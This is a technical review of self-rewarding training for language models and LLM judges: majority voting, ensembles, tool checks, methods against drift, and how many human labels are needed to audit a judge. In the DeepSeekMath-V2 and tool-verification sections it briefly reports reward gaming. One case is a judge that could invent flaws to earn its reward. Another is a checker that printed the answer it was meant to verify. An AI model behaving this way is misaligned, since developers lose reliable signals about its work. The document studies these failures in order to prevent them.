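In the paper's headline result, the ensemble beat the best other self-rewarding method by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training on true answers. These are relative differences, equal to 2.2 and 1.4 points on the mathematics benchmarks. On arithmetic, the ensemble beat the best other method by 11 points but was about 22 points behind training on true answers.

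The last column shows a loss that average accuracy does not capture. Before training, the model found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 89.2% of the arithmetic problems. After training, that share fell to 60.2% with majority voting and 75.8% with the ensemble. The ensemble preserved more of the right minority answers, but it still lost many.

Pooling the votes produced most of the gain on arithmetic, raising accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6% without the softer rewards or any other refinement.

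### When ensemble members share errors

Two copies of a seed model begin with the same blind spots, but training on different data made Tan and colleagues' models differ. At the start, the ensemble's vote was 0.5 points more accurate than its average member. This advantage grew to 4.9 points 40% of the way through training, then shrank to 2.1 points by the end. The members' errors may have become more alike again, although a vote also has less to correct as each model improves.

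The method trains on fewer of the 16 answers when the ensemble is unsure, because disagreement may mean the majority is wrong. It used an average of 12.0 answers when the majority was right and 11.3 when it was wrong, so the ensemble's confidence only weakly indicated its mistakes. Selection still lowered the reward noise on problems with a wrong majority from 65.5% to 50.5%.

Adding more copies didn't solve this. With the total number of samples fixed, eight models scored 37.2 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.5 for two, and needed about four times as much memory. Models from different developers would presumably start with fewer errors in common, but they still share many errors when they act as judges.

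An ensemble of judges could be trained in the same way, but Tan and colleagues tested only problem solvers. In one of their methods, the model judged its own answers. After training, it scored 13.4 on the mathematics benchmarks, far below the untrained model's 25.7, so replacing a vote with an untested judge can leave a model worse than it was before training.

### Checking the votes with a tool

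A computer program can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own judgments. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second language model wrote a short Python program to recompute each answer. An answer that matched the program's result counted as five votes instead of one.

Suppose seven samples give the answer 15 and three give 12. If the program confirms two of the 12s and none of the 15s, 12 gets 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 votes and beats 15, which would have won under plain voting.

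Liao and colleagues compared this method with plain majority voting on five models and three sets of mathematics problems, and it did better in all 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on the hardest set, AIME 2024, but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on the easiest, MATH-500. The MATH-500 gain is smaller than the variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain why the method did better in all 15 comparisons.

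The majority answer was wrong much more often on harder problems, yet the check changed the label on only 5.4% of problems in AIME, the hardest set, compared with 10.75% in AMC, a medium-difficulty set, and 12.87% in MATH-500. Most wrong majorities on AIME therefore probably went uncorrected. The larger gain on AIME must come from a few valuable corrections, or from effects that a count of changed labels doesn't capture.

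The checks were also unreliable. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the checker judged about 73% of answers correctly, but well under half of the answers it approved were correct. An approval can still be useful if correct answers are even rarer among the rest, so Liao and colleagues gave approved answers extra votes. This worked better than discarding all the other answers.

Accuracy on AIME was 20.8% when the checker could run a program, compared with 18.3% when a checker of the same size only read the solution. A checker with 0.5 billion parameters lowered a small model's average from 15.7% under plain voting to 14.3%. In one example, it wrote a few comments about the problem and then a program that printed the answer it was supposed to check, which adds votes to a wrong answer while appearing to be an independent check.

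The largest benefit came on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. This is strong evidence that outside checks help on questions a tool can settle, but it doesn't show whether they help on other questions.

None of these tests trained a judge. A judge comparing two programs could run both, but no short calculation will show which of two condolence letters is better. For the wool jumper, a judge could look up washing instructions, but this would help only if it found a reliable source and interpreted it correctly.

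### Putting less trust in the majority

Several remedies keep the vote but change how strongly the model learns from it. They are needed partly because GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, gives the most weight per sample to winning answers with the fewest votes, which are the least reliable labels. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a problem and divides by the standard deviation, so rarer rewards count for more. If the winning answer has only 2 of 16 votes, each sample with that answer gets a weight of about 2.6, compared with about 0.4 if it has 14 votes.

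*Hi-TTRL* (2026) reports this pattern in a small mathematics model. Votes with less than 25% agreement gave unreliable labels and large wrong updates, while votes with at least 75% agreement gave reliable labels but little to learn from. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead finds that most false rewards come from answers that appear moderately often. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an answer only when agreement meets a strict standard, and adds negative labels to rule out other answers.

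Weak majorities are less of a problem for a pairwise judge. One of the two verdicts must receive at least half of the votes, so the winning verdict never gets a push stronger than 1. A judge's blind spots are still a problem because they produce strong majorities, which these methods tend to treat as reliable.

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, combined three precautions. They treated every answer as a possible label, giving more weight to the frequent ones, instead of choosing a single answer as the label. When no answer had at least 3 of 16 votes, they penalised all 16. They also gave less weight throughout training to problems on which the seed model's answers had disagreed. The penalty applies where agreement is lowest, although the abstract describes the method as penalising "overconfident" answers.

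Across six tests of mathematics and science, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 38.0 before training, 42.2 after training with plain majority voting, 51.0 with RESTRAIN and 51.4 with true answers. RESTRAIN nearly matched true answers overall because it did better on the science questions. On the four mathematics tests, the averages were 40.0 for plain voting, 46.1 for RESTRAIN and 49.0 for true answers. In mathematics, the subject used for training, RESTRAIN therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between plain voting and true answers.

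The result was very sensitive to the settings.

| Setting | Score with a lower value | Score with the chosen value | Score with a higher value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How evenly to spread weight over the answers | 42.2 (0.25) | 51.0 (0.5) | 37.0 (1) |
| Size of the penalty | 44.0 (0.1) | 51.0 (1) | 39.1 (2) |
| Votes an answer needs to avoid the penalty | 42.5 (2) | 51.0 (3) | 43.0 (5) |

Small changes to the settings removed nearly all of the advantage over plain voting, and one change left the model worse than before training. Yu and colleagues report these scores on the same six tests as their main result, so part of the advantage may come from choosing the best settings after seeing the scores. A developer without true answers would have no obvious way to find those settings.

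The method would also need changes to train a pairwise judge. With 16 verdicts and two options, the winning option always has at least eight votes, so a threshold of three would never trigger the penalty. If all 16 verdicts favoured boiling water for the wool jumper, RESTRAIN would give that label full weight.

### Acting before the majority settles

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy on individual problems during majority-vote training. In their main analysis, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while the model learned to solve only 0.7% that it had previously got wrong. Much of the overall improvement came from more reliable answers to problems the model could already solve.

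Some of their figures are hard to reconcile. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, they report that 53.8% of problems got worse, by an average of 63 percentage points, yet overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. For that to happen, the other problems would have had to improve by an average of about 91 points. The two measurements probably used different samples or starting points, so the ratio of damage to learning is only a rough guide.

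The proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often the majority answer to each problem changes from one training step to the next. On MATH-500, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of Llama's samples while the majority answer was still changing often, but in only 3.3% once the majority had settled. These samples presumably come from problems where training ended badly, since Llama's overall accuracy was much higher than 3.3%.

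TTRL-Guard lowers rewards while the majority answer is unstable, and gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a previously disputed answer becomes dominant, the method randomly skips some of the training on that problem.

The method raised average accuracy over plain voting from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. For Llama, it also cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Lin and colleagues say the method works best when the model starts with 30% to 70% accuracy, and that its settings may need adjusting for each dataset.

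TTRL-Guard was tested only on mathematics. Its main limitation for judges is that the majority verdict on a blind spot may never change. The method slightly lowers rewards on problems whose majority has been strong from the start, but it does so for easy cases and blind spots alike. It is better suited to preventing split verdicts from becoming new confident errors.

### A verifier that learns from the votes

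Of these experiments, *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training a judge. It trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to verify solutions. The model attempts each problem 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label. The model then checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. If most of its verdicts are "correct", the problem is used for training; otherwise it is dropped.

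The model also learns from these labels how to verify answers. It is rewarded for judging the majority answer correct and the least common answer incorrect. The label on the least common answer is usually right, because a rare answer to a mathematics problem is seldom correct. The label on the majority answer is wrong whenever the majority is wrong and the verifier does not detect the error.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base became substantially better at verification during training. It rejected about 22% of wrong solutions at the start and nearly 50% by the end, while rejecting only about 5% of right ones throughout. If 75 of 100 voted labels were right, a verifier with the final rates would keep about 71 right labels and 12 or 13 wrong ones, so 85% of the labels used in training would be right. That is close to the 88% that Pan and colleagues measured, compared with about 70% under plain voting.

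Discarding problems on which the winning answer had less than 10% or 20% of the votes made the labels more accurate at first, but the advantage disappeared as the model's answers converged. This is direct evidence that an agreement filter loses its value during training. Reading the reasoning exposed some errors that could not be found by counting answers.

On four tests of mathematics and science, CoVerRL's first answers were 2.7 to 3.8 points more accurate than those from plain voting. When the model could revise answers that its verifier had rejected, the lead was 4.7 to 5.9 points. Lin and colleagues, who ran CoVerRL as a comparison for their own method, found that it beat plain voting by 3.5, 1.0 and 0.4 points on their three models. CoVerRL's benefit therefore seems to vary with the model and training set-up.

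Pan and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench, which none of them had trained on.

| Model | Before training | After CoVerRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 46.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 60.9 |

These scores show that a model can train on its own votes about mathematics and become a better judge of other answers. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the verifier's training, because there is no RewardBench score for the same models after plain voting. Two of the models also started below 50, roughly the score expected from guessing, so part of their gain may come from learning to give a usable verdict.

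The verifier broke easily when Pan and colleagues changed its setup. Without written reasoning, its output shrank within 100 steps to phrases such as "The answer is correct." Another version used an earlier method that didn't balance right and wrong examples. That verifier came to reject nearly everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. Using equal numbers of right and wrong examples and a different training algorithm prevented this.

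Even the working version accepted about half of the wrong solutions. When the model produces a wrong solution and also accepts it, training strengthens both mistakes. CoVerRL therefore helps where the model can detect errors it tends to make. A pairwise judge would also need another source of examples that are reliably wrong, because with only two verdicts there is no rare answer to label as incorrect.

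### Keeping an earlier model as a reference

An easy way to check a model's judgments is to compare them with those of its previous version. *CREAM* (2024) does this for a language model that ranks its own answers and then trains on the rankings. It measures how well the current model's ranking agrees with the previous model's, and relies less on rankings on which the two disagree.

*CREAM* compared the previous model with an outside reward model as the reference. Averaged over five benchmarks, Llama-3 rose from 80.2 to 81.7 in the next round with the previous model and to 81.6 with the outside one. The weaker Llama-2 fell from 49.4 to 48.8 with the previous model but rose to 50.2 with the outside one. The differences are small, but they fit the theory that an earlier version is a useful reference only if it was already good. If both versions share an error, comparing them doesn't reveal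 it. These scores measure answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence about the model's judgments.

Liang and colleagues applied the same idea to a judge through a memory of past labels, and removing that memory lowered the judge's average benchmark score. RESTRAIN provides a sharper comparison, although it trained problem solvers rather than judges. In that study, Yu and colleagues weighted each problem by how often the model agreed with itself. When they calculated the weights once from the seed model, accuracy kept improving. When they recalculated them from the current model, training collapsed after about 100 steps. Without any weights, accuracy rose at first but dropped sharply after 1,500 steps. A model's growing confidence is evidently a poor guide to how much it should learn from each problem.

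Yu and colleagues also compared fresh majority votes with votes taken once from the seed model, without RESTRAIN's other changes. On competition mathematics, the seed model's labels gave slightly better results for Qwen3-4B-Base (43.1 against 42.2) and OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base (32.8 against 30.6). On a set of synthetic problems, they did slightly worse for Qwen (41.4 against 41.8). Using old labels therefore did little harm, at least in these runs.

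These comparisons keep the labels or weights fixed while the model continues to change, so they don't test restarting from the seed model. The best direct comparison of restarting and continuing is still Radhakrishnan and colleagues' work on image classifiers, where continuing did better, but with thousands of true labels in every round. A proper test would involve training the same judge both ways on the same prompts and comparing the two versions' errors on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs after each round.

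### Adding some human labels

Human labels can correct a mistake that the model makes every time, which neither more samples nor an older version of the model can do. *TRUER* (2026) takes an indirect approach, using a limited set of problems with true answers to train a rectifier, a component that corrects majority-vote rewards on other problems. Training concentrates on cases where the majority was wrong or a minority was right.

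*TRUER* improved on plain voting in every configuration tested and came closer to the results of training on true answers. This suggests that a small number of labels can also help correct unlabeled cases, if wrong majorities have features in common. A rectifier trained on pairs about cooking might learn that a judge overrates long answers, which would help with pairs about wool, but it probably wouldn't learn facts specific to wool, such as that boiling water shrinks it.

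The method was tested on problem solvers, and it doesn't add human labels to each round of a judge's training. He, Wang and colleagues came closer to doing this with their reward models. On the Chat Hard pairs, the Llama model that kept its human labels improved, while PairRM, which trained only on its own labels, got worse. But the two models also differed in size, design and starting accuracy, so the human labels may explain only part of the difference in results.

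A fair comparison would start every run with the same judge and the same human labels, and vary only whether later rounds keep those labels and what share of each batch they make up. The share is worth varying because Arazo and colleagues' image classifiers did worse with either too many or too few true labels per batch. The best share for a judge could be quite different, especially if the human labels are inconsistent or cover few of the kinds of cases the judge gets wrong.

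## Ways to detect drift, and how many labels they need

A developer can compute many statistics from a judge's verdicts alone, at almost no cost. But only true labels can show whether a change in these statistics comes from drift or greater accuracy, so the statistics can only warn of a possible problem. Some changes are a good reason to stop training, but a steady or improving value is very little evidence that the judge hasn't drifted.

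### Signals that need no true labels

The agreement rate and the share of judgments that a self-agreement filter keeps rise both when a judge learns something and when training confirms its errors, as in the worked example with 100 pairs. A fall in either can mean that the new cases are harder or that training has damaged the judge.

The distribution of scores can reveal a change in standards. For example, the Meta-Rewarding judge gave higher scores to answers that had not changed. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a similar shift without any training. When most of the worked examples in a judge's prompt were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate on one dataset was 29.5 points above the human consensus, and its agreement with people did not improve. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejection, the judge was close to the human consensus.

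For a pairwise judge, the developer can track how often the longer answer wins. A rise isn't always drift, because longer answers can be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a set of machine-written summaries where people scored the longer ones higher. Correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the best summaries.

The share of verdicts a judge has flipped on a frozen set of pairs is an upper bound on the accuracy it has lost on that set. A judge that has flipped 3% of its verdicts can have lost at most 3 percentage points, but it may instead have gained up to 3. If it has flipped none, it still makes all its old errors on those pairs.

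A judge's consistency when the order of the answers is swapped falls as its position bias grows. Consistency rises when the judge evaluates the answers more carefully, but also when it starts to favor a feature that stays with an answer in either position, such as length. Distance from the seed model (usually measured as KL divergence) jumped when Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed, so a sudden jump is a good reason to stop training. However, the distance also grows with useful learning, and it grows only slightly when the judge becomes more certain of a verdict the seed model already favored.

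All of these signals can look normal while the judge becomes more consistently wrong about one topic. Suppose the judge has no position bias, and the filter keeps a pair if at least 12 of 15 verdicts match. A frozen set contains 900 ordinary pairs, on which 80% of the seed model's verdicts are right, and 100 pairs about washing wool, on which 20% are right. After several rounds, 95% of the verdicts on the ordinary pairs are right, but only 5% of those on the wool pairs are.

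| Signal | Ordinary pairs | Wool pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two verdicts on the same pair agree | 68% → 90.5% | 68% → 90.5% |
| Retained share | 65% → 99% | 65% → 99% |
| Verdicts for the first answer | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| Majority verdicts that flipped | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Verdict unchanged after a swap | 68% → 90.5% | 68% → 90.5% |
| KL divergence from the seed model | 0 → 0.09 | 0 → 0.09 |
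| Verdicts that are right (needs labels) | 80% → 95% | 20% → 5% |

Only the last row differs between the two kinds of pair. Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 86%, so even a labelled test would not reveal the problem unless it counted the wool pairs separately.

### Why the judge's own verdicts can't settle the question

The columns would match with other numbers too. If boiling water were good for wool, the same judge reading the same wool pairs would give the same verdicts, so any statistic computed from those verdicts would have the same value. But a judge that had been right on 95% of the pairs would now be right on 5%, so no such statistic can be used to distinguish the two cases.

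Adding more judges does not remove this symmetry. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) gives each labeller a reliability θ, from −1 for always wrong to 1 for always right, and assumes that the labellers make their errors independently. Reversing the sign of every θ leaves the pattern of labels unchanged. With three labellers, a developer can still work out the size of θ from how often they agree. Let c₁₂ be the rate at which labellers 1 and 2 agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Then c₁₂ = θ₁θ₂, and so

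θ₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

If each of three judges agrees with each of the others on 68% of the wool pairs, each c is 0.36 and θ is either 0.6 or −0.6. This means the judges are either each right 80% of the time or each right 20% of the time. The usual way to choose between these is to assume that labellers are, on average, right more often than wrong. That assumption is reasonable across all cases but false on a blind spot that the judges share.

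Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, prove that their estimates work under the same assumption of independent errors. AI judges often violate this assumption because different models make many of the same errors.

Disagreement is more informative because it shows the minimum number of errors. If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 pairs, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so at least one has made 15 or more mistakes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to judges that can also declare a tie. In its example, two graders assessed the same 25 pairs, and one declared 10 ties and the other three. For every possible number of wins and ties in the true answers, at least one grader had to be below 50% accuracy on some type of verdict. This alarm never fires falsely,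 but it doesn't identify the faulty grader, and it can't fire when all the judges make the same mistake.

### An audit with human labels

A useful audit includes a fixed set of human-labelled pairs that the developer never uses for training. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that because the pairs and their labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can change the result. The developer also needs fresh samples, because the cases the judge is now labelling may be harder than the fixed ones or cover new subjects.

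The fresh samples should include both kept and discarded cases. Labels on the kept cases measure how much of the training data is wrong, and labels on the discarded cases show what the judge is missing. If the developer samples the two groups equally, overall accuracy has to be weighted by each group's share of all cases. For example, if the filter keeps 70% of cases, and the judge is right on 80% of those and 50% of the discarded cases, its overall accuracy is 71%.

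*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind at Netflix, where LLM judges check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. These judges learn through changes to their written criteria, guided by human labels. During tests, people rated about 300 fresh explanations a week, drawn in fixed proportions from those served immediately, those served after revision and those dropped. The sample favoured newer titles, where drift was most likely. At least three people rated each explanation, and their majority verdict counted as the correct label.

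Netflix's system raises an alert if a judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average human rater. The threshold drops in weeks when the cases are hard for people too, but it can be loose. If three raters match the majority on 95%, 90% and 85% of cases, the standard deviation is 5 points, and the judge can fall to 80% without an alert. No alert occurred during the five-week test, so the automatic response to drift has not been tried in live use.

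Human mistakes also affect the audit. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, a comparison with imperfect human labels measures agreement with the annotators rather than accuracy. If annotators mislabel a random 5% of pairs, a judge with 90% accuracy will appear to have 86%. If the next round's annotators mislabel 10%, the same judge will appear to have fallen to 82%. A fixed set avoids this false alarm because its labels don't change between rounds.

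The audit should record both the majority verdict on each labelled pair and how many of the judge's samples are correct. In the wool example, the majority verdict was wrong from the start and stayed wrong. Only the share of correct samples, which fell from 20% to 5%, shows that training confirmed the error.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose that the developer labels a separate random sample in each of two rounds, and wants to know whether accuracy has fallen from p₁ to p₂. The number of labels needed in each round is about:

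n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n is about 683 labels per round. With 300 labels per round, the smallest fall the test would detect this reliably is from 90% to about 82%.

Sampling each kind of case separately can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose wool pairs make up 5% of all cases, and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls by only 2 points, and detecting that takes about 3,800 labels per round. If the developer samples wool pairs separately, about 20 labels per round are enough, or a few more with an exact test, which is safer for such small samples.

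Li found the same effect when monitoring the quality of a product. When quality fell in only one category, a monitor that pooled the categories never detected the drop at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each category separately did. The developer has to know which categories to track, however, and tracking many produces more false alarms. Dividing the 5% false-alarm risk among 20 kinds of case limits these but roughly doubles the labels needed for each kind.

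Reusing the same pairs in both rounds usually needs fewer labels, because differences in difficulty between the two samples disappear. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for such paired designs. Without any help from model predictions, it reduces to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here d is the share of pairs on which the judge changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Detecting the same fall takes about 306 pairs if d is 10% and about 620 if d is 20%, at which point most of the advantage is gone.

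For a pairwise judge, most of those pairs don't need a label, because the judge is as right or wrong as it was before wherever its verdict hasn't flipped. With d at 10%, only about 31 of the 306 pairs would have flipped, and a 5-point fall in accuracy would mean that roughly 23 had gone from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. The developer could have annotators label just those 31, without telling them which verdict was newer. This test needs few labels to detect a change in accuracy, but it doesn't reveal errors that the judge had from the start.

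Rerunning a standard significance test whenever a new result arrives is a common practice that causes false alarms. When Li did this on streams of results from a judge that had never changed, the test gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The developer starts with a balance of 1 and, before each new result, bets part of it that the judge has shifted relative to the human labels. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets break even on average, so the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the developer checks. The method correctly attributed a silent change of model version to the judge in all 60 runs. Gradual drift from self-training could take longer to detect.

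Using the fixed set to choose the best round also tends to inflate the chosen judge's score. Suppose five rounds produce five judges, all with 90% accuracy. If each takes a separate test of 300 pairs, the best of the five will score about 92% on average, by luck. Giving all five the same 300 pairs makes their scores move together, which reduces the effect, but the developer will still tend to choose the judge that happens to suit those pairs. If the developer keeps changing the filter and choosing judges by these scores, the set no longer gives a fair estimate of accuracy. A second labelled set, used only once at the end, avoids this.

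### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines cheap predictions on many cases with true labels on a few:

estimate = average prediction on all cases + average of (true value − prediction) on the labelled cases

To audit a judge in this way, the developer needs predictions of whether its verdicts are right. The developer can get these from a second judge, by predicting that the audited judge is right when the two agree and wrong when they disagree. Suppose they agree on 88% of 10,000 unlabelled pairs. On 300 labelled pairs, they agree on 87%, but the audited judge is right on only 84%. Agreement therefore overstates the audited judge's accuracy by 3 points, and subtracting these from 88% gives an estimate of 85%.

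Chen and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the saving. When there are many unlabelled cases, the number of labels needed falls by about R², the squared correlation between the predictions and the true values. The formula gives these savings when both judges are right 90% of the time:

| Share of the audited judge's errors that the checking judge repeats | Labels saved |
| --- | --- |
| 10% (unrelated errors) | 39% |
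| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 4% |

The estimate remains valid in all three cases, but most of the saving disappears when the judges share blind spots.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many labels any such method can save. If the judge supplying the predictions matches the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, R² can't exceed one half. No unbiased method can then cut the number of labels by more than half, however many of the judge's verdicts it uses. When one pairwise judge audits another, this condition means that the checking judge is no more accurate than the audited one. At best, the 683 labels per round would fall to about 342.

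The limit is looser if the checking judge is more accurate than the audited judge. If it makes half as many errors, the number of labels could fall to a quarter. The proof also assumes that the developer draws the labelled cases at random, and sampling each kind of case separately might save somewhat more. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the saving exceeded one half only when a stronger model judged a weaker one, and it was often much smaller.

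A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that fewer human labels are needed. Suppose an audited judge is right 95% of the time and the checking judge approves 95% of its verdicts at random. The checking judge will approve a right verdict or reject a wrong one in 90.5% of cases, but it will save no labels because its decisions are unrelated to whether the verdicts are right. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using a judge's scores to save labels only if R² is at least 0.4, and sets a minimum of 15 human labels. Arawjo also found that the risk of a false finding in significance tests on uncorrected judge scores is often highest at "almost perfect" agreement with people, presumably because consistent scores make even a small bias look significant.

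Other methods use a judge with known error rates to estimate how good a model's answers are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this correction:

share of good answers = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 70%, and the judge accepts 66% of answers, the corrected estimate is that 60% are good.

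Drift makes this correction misleading if the developer keeps using the old error rates. Suppose training makes the judge more lenient, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. It now accepts 77% of the same answers, and correcting with the old rates gives an estimate of 78%. The answers seem to have improved by 18 points, although only the judge has changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a related failure when a judge's error rates differed between two models. Using the same rates for both gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

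A self-trained judge's error rates therefore have to be measured again after every round, which takes human labels. Lee and colleagues compared this correction with using the same number of human labels to assess the answers directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise than direct assessment. Even in the most favourable case, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right about 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise. PPI can be more precise than this correction, but Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled cases contain a different share of good answers from the rest, so its labels should come from a fresh random sample.

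### Public benchmarks and planted errors

A public benchmark offers a fixed set with free labels, but it is a weak way to detect drift. Its pairs may have little in common with the cases that the judge now labels. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, argue that the standard evaluation of such judges neglects answers from newer models and questions that the judge has not seen. A judge can also score well on a benchmark by learning how its training pairs were constructed, which may be part of why the Self-Taught Evaluators judge gained so much on RewardBench and so little on MT-Bench. Developers often choose between versions by their benchmark scores, and this reuse makes the scores less reliable, as it would with any test set. Errors on a narrow topic also barely change the score. If only three of 3,000 pairs concern wool, getting all three wrong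 lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point.

Deliberately planted errors can test a suspected blind spot. For example, the developer takes a sound answer about washing wool, adds an instruction to use boiling water, and records how often the judge prefers the original in each round. The developer already knows which answer is better, so a hundred such pairs take little work to label, even on a subject that would seldom appear in a random sample. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses texts in which the faulty passages are marked, and a small language model checks whether the judge's complaint refers to the right passage. This can expose a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, although no person checked the small model's decisions.

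People still need to check the edits. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests judges with controlled changes to a text, some of which should make no difference to the verdict. Two of the five types of edit meant to be harmless failed a check for human agreement, partly because one reader in three thought that making a reference more precise changed the meaning. The planted errors should also come from a different procedure than the one that made the training pairs, because otherwise the judge can pass by recognising how the errors were made.

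Planted errors only test for faults that someone has thought of, so they can't replace fresh samples. Kong and colleagues used both. Writers composed examples of known faults, and raters reviewed new explanations every week. The weekly reviews turned up problems that would not have shown up in the agreement scores, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

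## Reports from evaluators in practical use

Developers who train a judge for a working system usually publish how well the finished system performs, but much less about how often the judge was wrong during development. Their reports can show that a method works well enough to build on. They are weaker evidence about whether training confirmed the judge's errors, because good overall performance can hide those errors.

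### A labelling rule for mathematical proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company DeepSeek let a judge take over labelling its own training data. The judge reads a written proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong. These scores are the reward for training a model that writes proofs.

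Mathematical experts produced the first labels by scoring proofs of competition problems. The judge's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. To prevent this, experts also graded the judge's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues used the grades to train a meta-judge that checks whether a reported flaw exists and justifies the score. They then multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-judge's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the judge's scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-judge awarded those grades, so part of the rise may come from the judge learning what earns high grades from it.

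As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took people longer to find. Shao and colleagues then automated the labelling:

1. The judge analyses each proof n times, independently.
2. The meta-judge checks each analysis that reports a flaw m times. The analysis is valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes the label.
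4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof is unresolved, and the developers discard it or send it to experts.

Shao and colleagues describe the rule without giving values for n, m and k. Suppose n is 16, k is 2, and the meta-judge always recognises a real flaw and never confirms an invented one. The table shows what then happens to a proof with one fatal flaw.

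| Share of analyses that find the flaw | Labelled as flawed | Unresolved | Labelled as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% | 37% | 44% |
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 85% |

This is much better than a majority vote, which would almost never detect a flaw that only 20% of analyses find. Increasing the number of analyses to 64 reduces the chance of labelling the proof as correct from 44% to 4% in the middle row, but only from 85% to 53% in the last row. If the judge never detects the flaw, the proof always gets the label 1.

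In the last two training rounds, this rule replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no agreement rate or number of proofs. The judge and meta-judge may also miss the same errors, because one model learned both tasks. From the second round on, that model started from a checkpoint that had also learned to write proofs. Meta-Rewarding similarly used a single model, and its meta-judge nearly collapsed. DeepSeek's version was better grounded in human judgment, since experts had supplied labels for the meta-judge's task.

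The best evidence that the judge is reliable comes from experts who graded the finished system's highest-scoring proofs from three competitions. They found complete solutions to 20 of 24 problems, including 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The system used the judge's scores to choose these proofs from large pools of candidates, so if the judge had often approved bad proofs, the experts would probably have found fewer complete solutions. But these results don't show how many labels were wrong in the last two rounds, or whether expert labels would have produced a better judge.

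### Proof judges that keep an outside check

*ProofVerifier* (2026) also used language models to label its training proofs, about 20,000 in all, but people audited the labels in slices. The audit took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling every proof by hand.

The same project tried fine-tuning a judge on the labelling models' written reasoning, using only cases where the models agreed. This made the judge's reasoning worse, probably because it picked up the models' stylistic quirks. The developers dropped this stage and went straight to reinforcement learning. They report the result in an appendix and give no figures.

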